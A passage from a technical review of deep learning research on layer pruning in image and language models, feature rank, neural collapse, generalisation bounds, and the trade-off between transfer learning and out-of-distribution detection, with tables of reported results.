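| Fully connected, 10 layers | CIFAR-10 | 45.4% | 56.68% | 56.82% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 60.8% | 88.79% | 88.89% |
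| ResNet-10 | CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 87.40% | 86.05% |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-100 | 76.9% | 57.34% | 58.17% |
| ResNet-34 | CUB | 44.2% | 47.75% | 50.94% |
| ResNet-10 | CUB | 74.4% | 36.02% | 25.04% |

ResNet-10 probably failed on CUB because the network is shallow, the task is hard and the cut was large. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 did not fail on the same data with smaller cuts.

Removing parameters can reduce computation by a much smaller proportion. VGG-11 lost 76.9% of its parameters on CIFAR-100, but the computation needed for training fell by only 19%. The connection between its two fully connected layers of 4,096 units has 16.8 million weights, but the network uses each of them only once per image, while it applies each convolutional filter at many positions. The method also has to train the full network until the cut, which limits the saving.

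Sciandra and colleagues also separated the effect of depth from that of parameter count. A full ResNet-10 for CIFAR-100 has about 4.9 million parameters and an accuracy of 59.53%. When they cut it after layer 2 and attached a linear classifier to all the remaining features, the shortened network had 6.6 million parameters but an accuracy of only 24.25%. Averaging each channel over the image before classification reduced the parameters to 82,240 and raised accuracy to 45.35%. Extra weights in the classifier could not replace the image processing done by the removed layers.

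Sciandra and colleagues considered using the threshold rank to decide where to cut, with the same cut-off as in the tunnel study (0.001 of the largest covariance eigenvalue). They rejected it because it took a lot of computation to measure for every layer and did not give a consistent signal. The rank was always lowest in the final layer and highest in the earliest ones. It gave a plausible place to cut in VGG networks and, less clearly, in ResNets. In fully connected networks, nearly every layer except the last often appeared informative by this measure, yet cutting by the variance ratio removed about half the parameters without loss of accuracy. Masarczyk and colleagues saw a clear fall in rank in similar fully connected networks, but trained them for 1,000 epochs instead of 300.

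### Cutting layers from language models

In an influential early paper, *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) chose which layers to remove by the angle between the input and output vectors of a block of layers for the last token of a text, not by rank. If a block barely turns the vector, later layers should receive almost the same input when the block is removed.

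After removing the block with the smallest angle, they briefly fine-tuned the rest of the model. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects where guessing scores 25%. As they removed more layers, accuracy stayed nearly level and then dropped sharply to the level of guessing. The drop came once they had removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Removing the deepest layers except the last worked about as well, but only when they fine-tuned the model afterwards.

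Even then, there was evidence that the removed layers had contributed to performance. The loss on next-token prediction rose steadily with the number of layers removed. Any amount of pruning lowered Llama 2 70B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed 25% of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuned the rest on answers written by the original model. The pruned model recovered about 90% of the original's performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks that required it to write out a solution or summary.

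Fine-tuning all the remaining weights on GSM8K problems did not restore the pruned models' original accuracy on that task. A pruned Llama improved from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. A pruned Qwen2.5 7B improved from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%, and a pruned Mistral 7B reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

Shrestha and colleagues then removed one layer at a time to find out which abilities failed. They gave the models 200 short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing certain layers near the middle of Llama sharply reduced accuracy, even though the model didn't have to write out any reasoning. Removing layer 23 of Qwen made it leave many more parentheses unbalanced in code. Summaries of news articles were much less affected.

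Pruning often makes a model's text repetitive or rambling, but this does not explain these failures. Mistral rambled after giving a valid answer when layer 24 was removed, but its scores did not fall. Removing layers near those that mattered most to Qwen's and Llama's performance on mathematics and code left their text largely fluent.

More retraining may help, and Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that recovery is impossible. They also tested Minitron, a Llama 3.1 model that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it kept 49.2% of the baseline performance on GSM8K and 34.3% on a programming test. These results are weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because Minitron's developers chose its layers and training data differently.

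### Why deep layers change so little

Deep layers may be easy to remove because a transformer adds each layer's output to a running sum, the residual stream. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After four layers, the stream has a length of 2, so the next layer's vector is 50% as long as the stream. After 100 layers, the stream has a length of 10, so the next vector is only 10% as long. Each layer also adds a new direction, so in this example the stream's rank is highest in the deep layers, where each layer's relative effect is smallest.

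In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakness of deep layers to growth in the running total of layer outputs. Most current language models use Pre-LN, which normalises the input to each layer but not the running total. As the total grows, a layer's Jacobian approaches the identity matrix, so the layer passes its input on almost unchanged. In DeepSeek 7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 2 13B, removing any one of many layers after the 18th had little effect on MMLU scores.

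A controlled comparison supports this explanation. Sun and colleagues trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they applied normalisation. In the Pre-LN model, removing almost any layer after the first had a negligible effect on performance on a set of science questions. In the model that normalised after each addition, the early layers were easier to remove than the later ones.

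Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ to slow the growth of the residual stream. It lowered the training loss in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. It is less clear whether it makes deep layers more useful. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it did not improve how models used their depth on three diagnostics, and found some evidence that it shifts computation to earlier layers. Models that gained layers gradually during training did use their depth more.

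Training deeper models from scratch also tests whether the extra depth is needed. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that deeper Pre-LN models use their layers less effectively. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), which compares models with up to 512 layers, Pre-LN models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers. However, models with DeepNet, a normalisation method designed for very deep networks, improved at every depth tested. The extra layers were therefore useful for language modelling, but the other two architectures wasted them.

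### What the late layers still do

A layer can change the residual stream only slightly and still matter. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B on mathematics problems and measured how much the outputs of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later computations considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less and had almost no effect on how the model processed later tokens.

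The layers in the second half were nevertheless about as important as the others for predicting the next token. When Csordás and colleagues applied the model's output layer to intermediate features, the predictions began to approach the final ones around the middle of the network. They concluded that the second half mostly refines the next-token probabilities, with each layer working largely independently. This may be why removing deep layers often does little harm to MMLU scores. Any change in the probability of the correct next token affects the loss, but a multiple-choice score changes only if a different option ranks highest.

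They also tested whether larger models use their extra depth for new kinds of computation. Linear maps from the features of Qwen2.5 1.5B to those of the 14B version worked best between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applied similar methods to the Qwen2.5 family and found underused depth across model sizes and training methods, though it describes its measures as somewhat unstable.

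### Removable at high rank, needed at low rank

A layer that adds almost nothing to a full-rank residual stream is easy to remove, even though its output has full rank. Conversely, a low-rank layer can be necessary. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the task is to detect whether they differ. A hidden layer that outputs the single number |x₁ − x₂| has rank 1, but a linear classifier cannot do the task without it, because no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1).

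Llama 3 models come close to showing both cases. Their middle layers have an entropy rank near 1 within a prompt, and the rank rises towards the output. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing single middle layers damaged arithmetic, while removing some of the deeper layers had little effect. If low rank meant redundancy, the middle layers should have been the easiest to remove. The comparison is imperfect because the low rank in the middle comes mostly from one extreme token.

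The similarity between a layer's input and output is a more direct guide to removal than rank, since it measures how much the layer changes its input. But removing layers chosen this way can still harm some abilities. When Shrestha and colleagues used similarity to choose which layers to cut from a Llama model, the pruned model recovered about 90% of the original's multiple-choice performance but lost more than a third of its performance on generative tasks.

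## Low rank, generalisation and transfer

Removing layers tests how much of a network its training task requires. According to the regularisation reading, using few directions also helps the network on new data. Whether it does depends on the data, since low rank could improve performance on new images of the training classes but harm it on classes the network has never seen.

### How a generalisation bound can depend on rank

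A generalisation bound limits the gap between a model's test error and its training error. Bounds that grow with the number of weights tell us little about overparameterised networks. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* proves a bound for fully connected networks that depends on the rank of each layer's features. Without its constants, logarithms and some conditions, it is

gap ≤ √(Σ (d_in + d_out) × r / n),

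where n is the number of training examples and the sum runs over the layers. For each layer, d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs, and r is the effective rank of the incoming features. A bound based on counting weights would have d_in × d_out in each term.

For a single layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and a rank of 10, trained on 50,000 examples, the formula gives 0.45. Counting all the weights instead gives 2.29, which is uninformative because a gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1.

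The proof starts with a probability distribution over networks, fixed before training. It measures a trained network's complexity by how unlikely a network drawn at random from this distribution is to behave almost the same way. Low-rank features make a match more likely because weights can change freely in directions the features don't use. In the example, 5,120 numbers describe what the layer does to its ten incoming directions and about as many specify those directions, for a total of roughly 1,024 × 10.

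Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links good generalisation to the simplicity of the one model an algorithm returns. The new bound is relevant to this objection because it differs between trained networks, but simplicity here is relative to a distribution that someone must choose in advance.

The proven bound also depends on how features vary across all possible inputs, which nobody can observe. Calculating the bound from the training examples alone requires assuming that the features of new examples vary in nearly the same directions. Whether trained networks satisfy this assumption is an open problem.

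### What the measurements show

The same study calculated the bound's complexity measure, the Riemannian dimension, for fully connected networks on MNIST and ResNets on CIFAR-10. The gap is in percentage points.

| Network | Parameters | Riemannian dimension | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, width 64 | 6.0 million | 64 million | 2.05 |
| Fully connected, width 512 | 8.4 million | 53 million | 1.86 |
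| Fully connected, width 4,096 | 115 million | 48 million | 2.10 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 8.8 million | 7.52 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | 10.0 million | 6.95 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 2.6 million | 5.76 |

Larger networks mostly had a lower Riemannian dimension, which a parameter count could not predict. The generalisation gap also mostly shrank as the ResNets grew, but it showed no steady trend on MNIST.

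The bound is still far too loose to explain the size of the gaps. For the widest network on MNIST (n = 60,000 training images), the square root of the ratio of Riemannian dimension to n is about 28, while the measured gap is 0.021. The Riemannian dimension also exceeds the number of parameters in every network in the table except the widest.

The effective ranks behind these totals are hard to interpret. Each is the number of eigenvalues of the feature Gram matrix that exceed a cut-off after multiplication by a factor that grows with the network's weights. The cut-off also differs between networks because the experimenters chose it to minimise the bound for each one. By this measure, late layers of the widest fully connected network used about 1/300 of their directions. But one of those layers had a rank of 12 out of 4,096, compared with 15 out of 64 in the narrowest network, so the ratio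 fell mainly because the layer was wider.

An earlier layer gives better evidence of compression, because it had 2,048 units in every network. Its rank fell from 2,048 in the narrowest network to 1,009 in the widest. But in the ResNets, the scaling and cut-off alone can lower the measured rank. The rank of the raw input images was 384 in ResNet-20 and 0 in ResNet-56, although both networks received CIFAR-10 images.

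None of these experiments manipulated rank. They changed width or depth and recorded what happened to both rank and the gap.

### Adding linear layers

Huh and colleagues came closer to manipulating rank directly. They replaced each weight matrix of a small image classifier with a product of several matrices, with no activation function between them. This adds no expressive power, but the extra depth favours low-rank features. On CIFAR-100, the expanded network overfitted less than the original, and most singular values of its Gram matrix were close to zero, unlike those of the original.

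The table gives test accuracy for a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. The first penalty is on the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 86.9% | 57.0% |
| Two matrices per layer | 89.1% | 61.2% |
| Four matrices per layer | 89.0% | 63.5% |
| Eight matrices per layer | 88.0% | 61.5% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 87.4% | 60.0% |
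| Penalty on stable rank | 87.6% | 58.3% |
| Penalty on effective rank | 86.9% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, using two matrices per layer raised accuracy from 57.3% to 59.1% in AlexNet, an early eight-layer classifier. ResNet-10 gained 0.9 points and ResNet-18 gained 0.4, but ResNet-34 and deeper versions gained nothing. Huh and colleagues suggest that too many layers can over-penalise the model. In a separate test, deeper networks struggled to fit even linear functions of high rank. A low-rank bias should therefore help only when the task needs few directions.

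The penalty on effective rank is the table's most direct test of whether low rank helps, and it barely improved accuracy. The comparison lists accuracies but not ranks, so the penalty may have lowered the rank less than the extra matrices did. Extra matrices also change the path of gradient descent, so their benefit need not come from low rank. Similarly, the narrow bottleneck that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested did not reproduce the benefit of sharpness-aware minimisation.

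### Correlations that change sign

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that, across six architecture families of image classifiers, more accurate models tended to have a higher effective dimension in the final layer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if low rank generally helped on the training task. However, more accurate models also tended to show stronger compression over the network as a whole.

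Among eight language models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, those with a lower final dimension tended to be more accurate, as did those with stronger compression. The correlation between compression and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.60, but with only eight models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 12% of the time. The models also ranged from 4.4 million to 125 million parameters, so model size could have affected both compression and accuracy.

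Another measure of compression gives similarly mixed results. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) estimated how much information each layer retains about its input, which is distinct from the layer's rank. The correlation between retained information and validation accuracy was strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the architecture and data set.

### Classes the network has never seen

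The harm from compression is clearer when a network's features are reused for a new task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then fitted linear probes at every layer to classify images from ten CIFAR-100 classes. In most experiments, the probe on the last layer before the tunnel was the most accurate. Accuracy on the new classes declined through the tunnel, along with the threshold rank (covariance eigenvalues, τ = 0.001). When they trained on CIFAR-100 classes and tested on CIFAR-10, the decline started at an earlier layer if there were fewer training classes.

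The training objective does not reward a ten-class network for keeping a direction that distinguishes two kinds of flower if neither is among its classes. Once a layer discards that direction, a probe on a later layer cannot recover it. But rank and depth change together through the tunnel, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having few directions from the effect of keeping the wrong ones.

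### Forgetting

In the tunnel-swapping experiment, VGG-19 learned two sets of five CIFAR-10 classes in turn. It showed catastrophic forgetting, with accuracy on the first set falling from 92.04% to 50.84% after it learned the second. Putting the old tunnel back did not help (50.66%), so the damage was in the extractor or in how the extractor fitted the old classifier.

Much of the useful information remained in the second task's extractor. A new probe trained on first-task data and attached directly to that extractor reached 74.4% accuracy. A retrained classifier reached only 56.1% when the old tunnel sat between it and the extractor. Shorter networks also forgot much less.

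Harun and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet-100 classes, and got the opposite results. The table gives accuracy on the first task. The last two columns show this accuracy after the researchers retrained on first-task data, starting from the extractor saved after the second task.

| Network and images | First extractor, own tunnel | First extractor, later tunnel | Recovery without a tunnel | Recovery with the first tunnel |
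|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 92.04% | 92.5% | 74.4% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-18, 32 × 32 pixels | 64.04% | 37.64% | 45.60% | 51.40% |
| ResNet-18, 224 × 224 pixels | 74.36% | 54.32% | 52.48% | 57.24% |

The ResNet's tunnel had learned something specific to its task, and it helped recovery. The studies differ in architecture, number of classes and images, so we cannot tell from them why the results differ. But tunnels are not always interchangeable, even when both tasks have the same number of classes.

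### Transfer against detection

In their temperature study, Masarczyk and colleagues changed the rank while keeping the architecture and data fixed. The table lists the logit rank and the loss of out-of-distribution accuracy for networks that started with usual or small logits. The logit rank is the number of singular values above PyTorch's default cut-off. The loss is how far the final layer's probe accuracy falls below the best layer's, as a fraction of the best accuracy.

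| Network | Training data | Logit rank, usual and small logits | Loss, usual and small logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 9 and 9 | 29% and 54% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 99 and 72 | 16% and 51% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-100 | 99 and 27 | 5% and 50% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 947 and 128 | 5% and 22% |

A loss of 50% means that if the best layer's probe scored 60%, the final layer's scored 30%. The ImageNet networks also differed in learning rate and training length, so temperature may not account for the whole change.

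Logit rank predicts the size of the loss poorly. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the loss nearly doubled while the logit rank stayed at nine, though earlier layers may have changed. In VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, the loss fell slightly, from 58% to 53%, although the rank dropped.

Stronger compression helps a network recognise that an image belongs to no known class. Masarczyk and colleagues tested this on CIFAR networks with NECO, a detection method that relies on the features of unfamiliar images being nearly perpendicular to the class means. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, small logits raised the score from 62.36% to 76.37%. A pretrained vision transformer improved much less, from 92.38% to 93.96%. Other detectors might benefit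 less because NECO relies on the geometry of neural collapse.

### Changing the degree of collapse

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tried to improve both transfer and out-of-distribution detection by using different layers for each. They added a term to the loss that pushes each image's features away from those of its nearest neighbour in the batch. This kept the features of the main network, the encoder, from collapsing and raised their rank. They placed a projector after the encoder, consisting of two layers with frozen weights that encourage collapse.

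In a 17-layer VGG variant trained on ImageNet-100, probes on the encoder had an average error of 41.85% on eight other data sets, compared with 66.36% for probes on the projector. The projector was better at detecting unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it accepted 65.10% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 87.62% for the encoder. A ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer showed the same trade-off between transfer and detection.

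Compared with ordinary training, the full method also reduced the VGG variant's transfer error from 49.54% to 41.85%, while test error on the original classes rose only from 12.18% to 12.62%. The vision transformer's transfer error barely changed (52.68% against 52.63%).

These experiments manipulated collapse, but their method also replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which does not depend on the other images in the batch. With batch normalisation, the method gave the VGG variant a transfer error of 51.96%, worse than under ordinary training. Group normalisation made the encoder less collapsed, as the hypothesis requires, but it may also help transfer in other ways.

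Training for longer may make features less useful for other tasks. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves that when a two-layer network starts with very small weights, its most influential units cluster around a few directions early in training, whatever the network's width. For one class of data sets, the paper also shows that this simplicity bias grows stronger late in training. Experiments on images that pair an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 picture supported the paper's hypothesis that networks trained to a very small loss are harder to adapt to new tasks.

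### More varied training data

Harun and colleagues (2024) found that the loss of out-of-distribution accuracy from compression depends on the training data. In paired experiments, the last hidden layer kept an average of 64.26% of the best layer's out-of-distribution accuracy without random cropping and flipping, and 78.41% with them. The number of classes had the largest effect on this share.

Compared with 32 × 32 images, the improvement was negligible at 64 × 64 and small at 224 × 224. But the improvement was large on a measure that multiplies accuracy on the training classes by accuracy on other data, because higher resolution improved accuracy in general.

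The share also varied with architecture, from 89.19% in an 11-layer VGG variant to 69.41% in a 17-layer one. Harun and colleagues proposed that the tunnel disappears when the training data are diverse enough. This fits the limit of K − 1 directions under neural collapse, since a network with more classes must discard less, but Harun and colleagues did not measure rank.

### RankMe as a predictor of transfer

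Training without labels doesn't indicate which few directions a later task will need, so keeping many is safer. Garrido and colleagues proved that the highest training accuracy a linear probe can reach increases with the rank of its input until the rank exceeds the number of classes. They then tested whether RankMe predicts accuracy on new data.

The RankMe study compared 110 networks trained with five self-supervised methods. Within a method, networks with a higher RankMe usually did better on both ImageNet and other data sets. Choosing training settings by the highest RankMe gave an ImageNet accuracy that was, on average, less than half a percentage point lower than choosing them with labelled validation images. The experimenters deliberately varied settings that change the rank, such as the weights of terms in the loss, but these settings can also affect accuracy in other ways.

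RankMe was less reliable in some cases:

- **Settings of some methods:** When they used RankMe to set one of the temperatures in DINO, average accuracy on other data sets was 52.6%, compared with 55.6% when they used ImageNet labels.
- **Few labels:** For SimCLR networks fine-tuned on 1% of ImageNet's labels, RankMe chose a temperature that gave 30.9%, while the best gave 34.6%.
- **Tasks with little to gain:** On satellite images, all the networks scored so similarly that rank had no clear relationship with accuracy.
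- **Very high ranks:** Some full-rank networks performed poorly. For networks trained on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, the experimenters had to exclude unrealistically high ranks before choosing.

*LiDAR* (2023) proposes another label-free measure, which builds on RankMe, and reports that this measure predicts probe accuracy better than RankMe does. Garrido and colleagues describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. Features made of random noise could have full rank and still be useless for every task.
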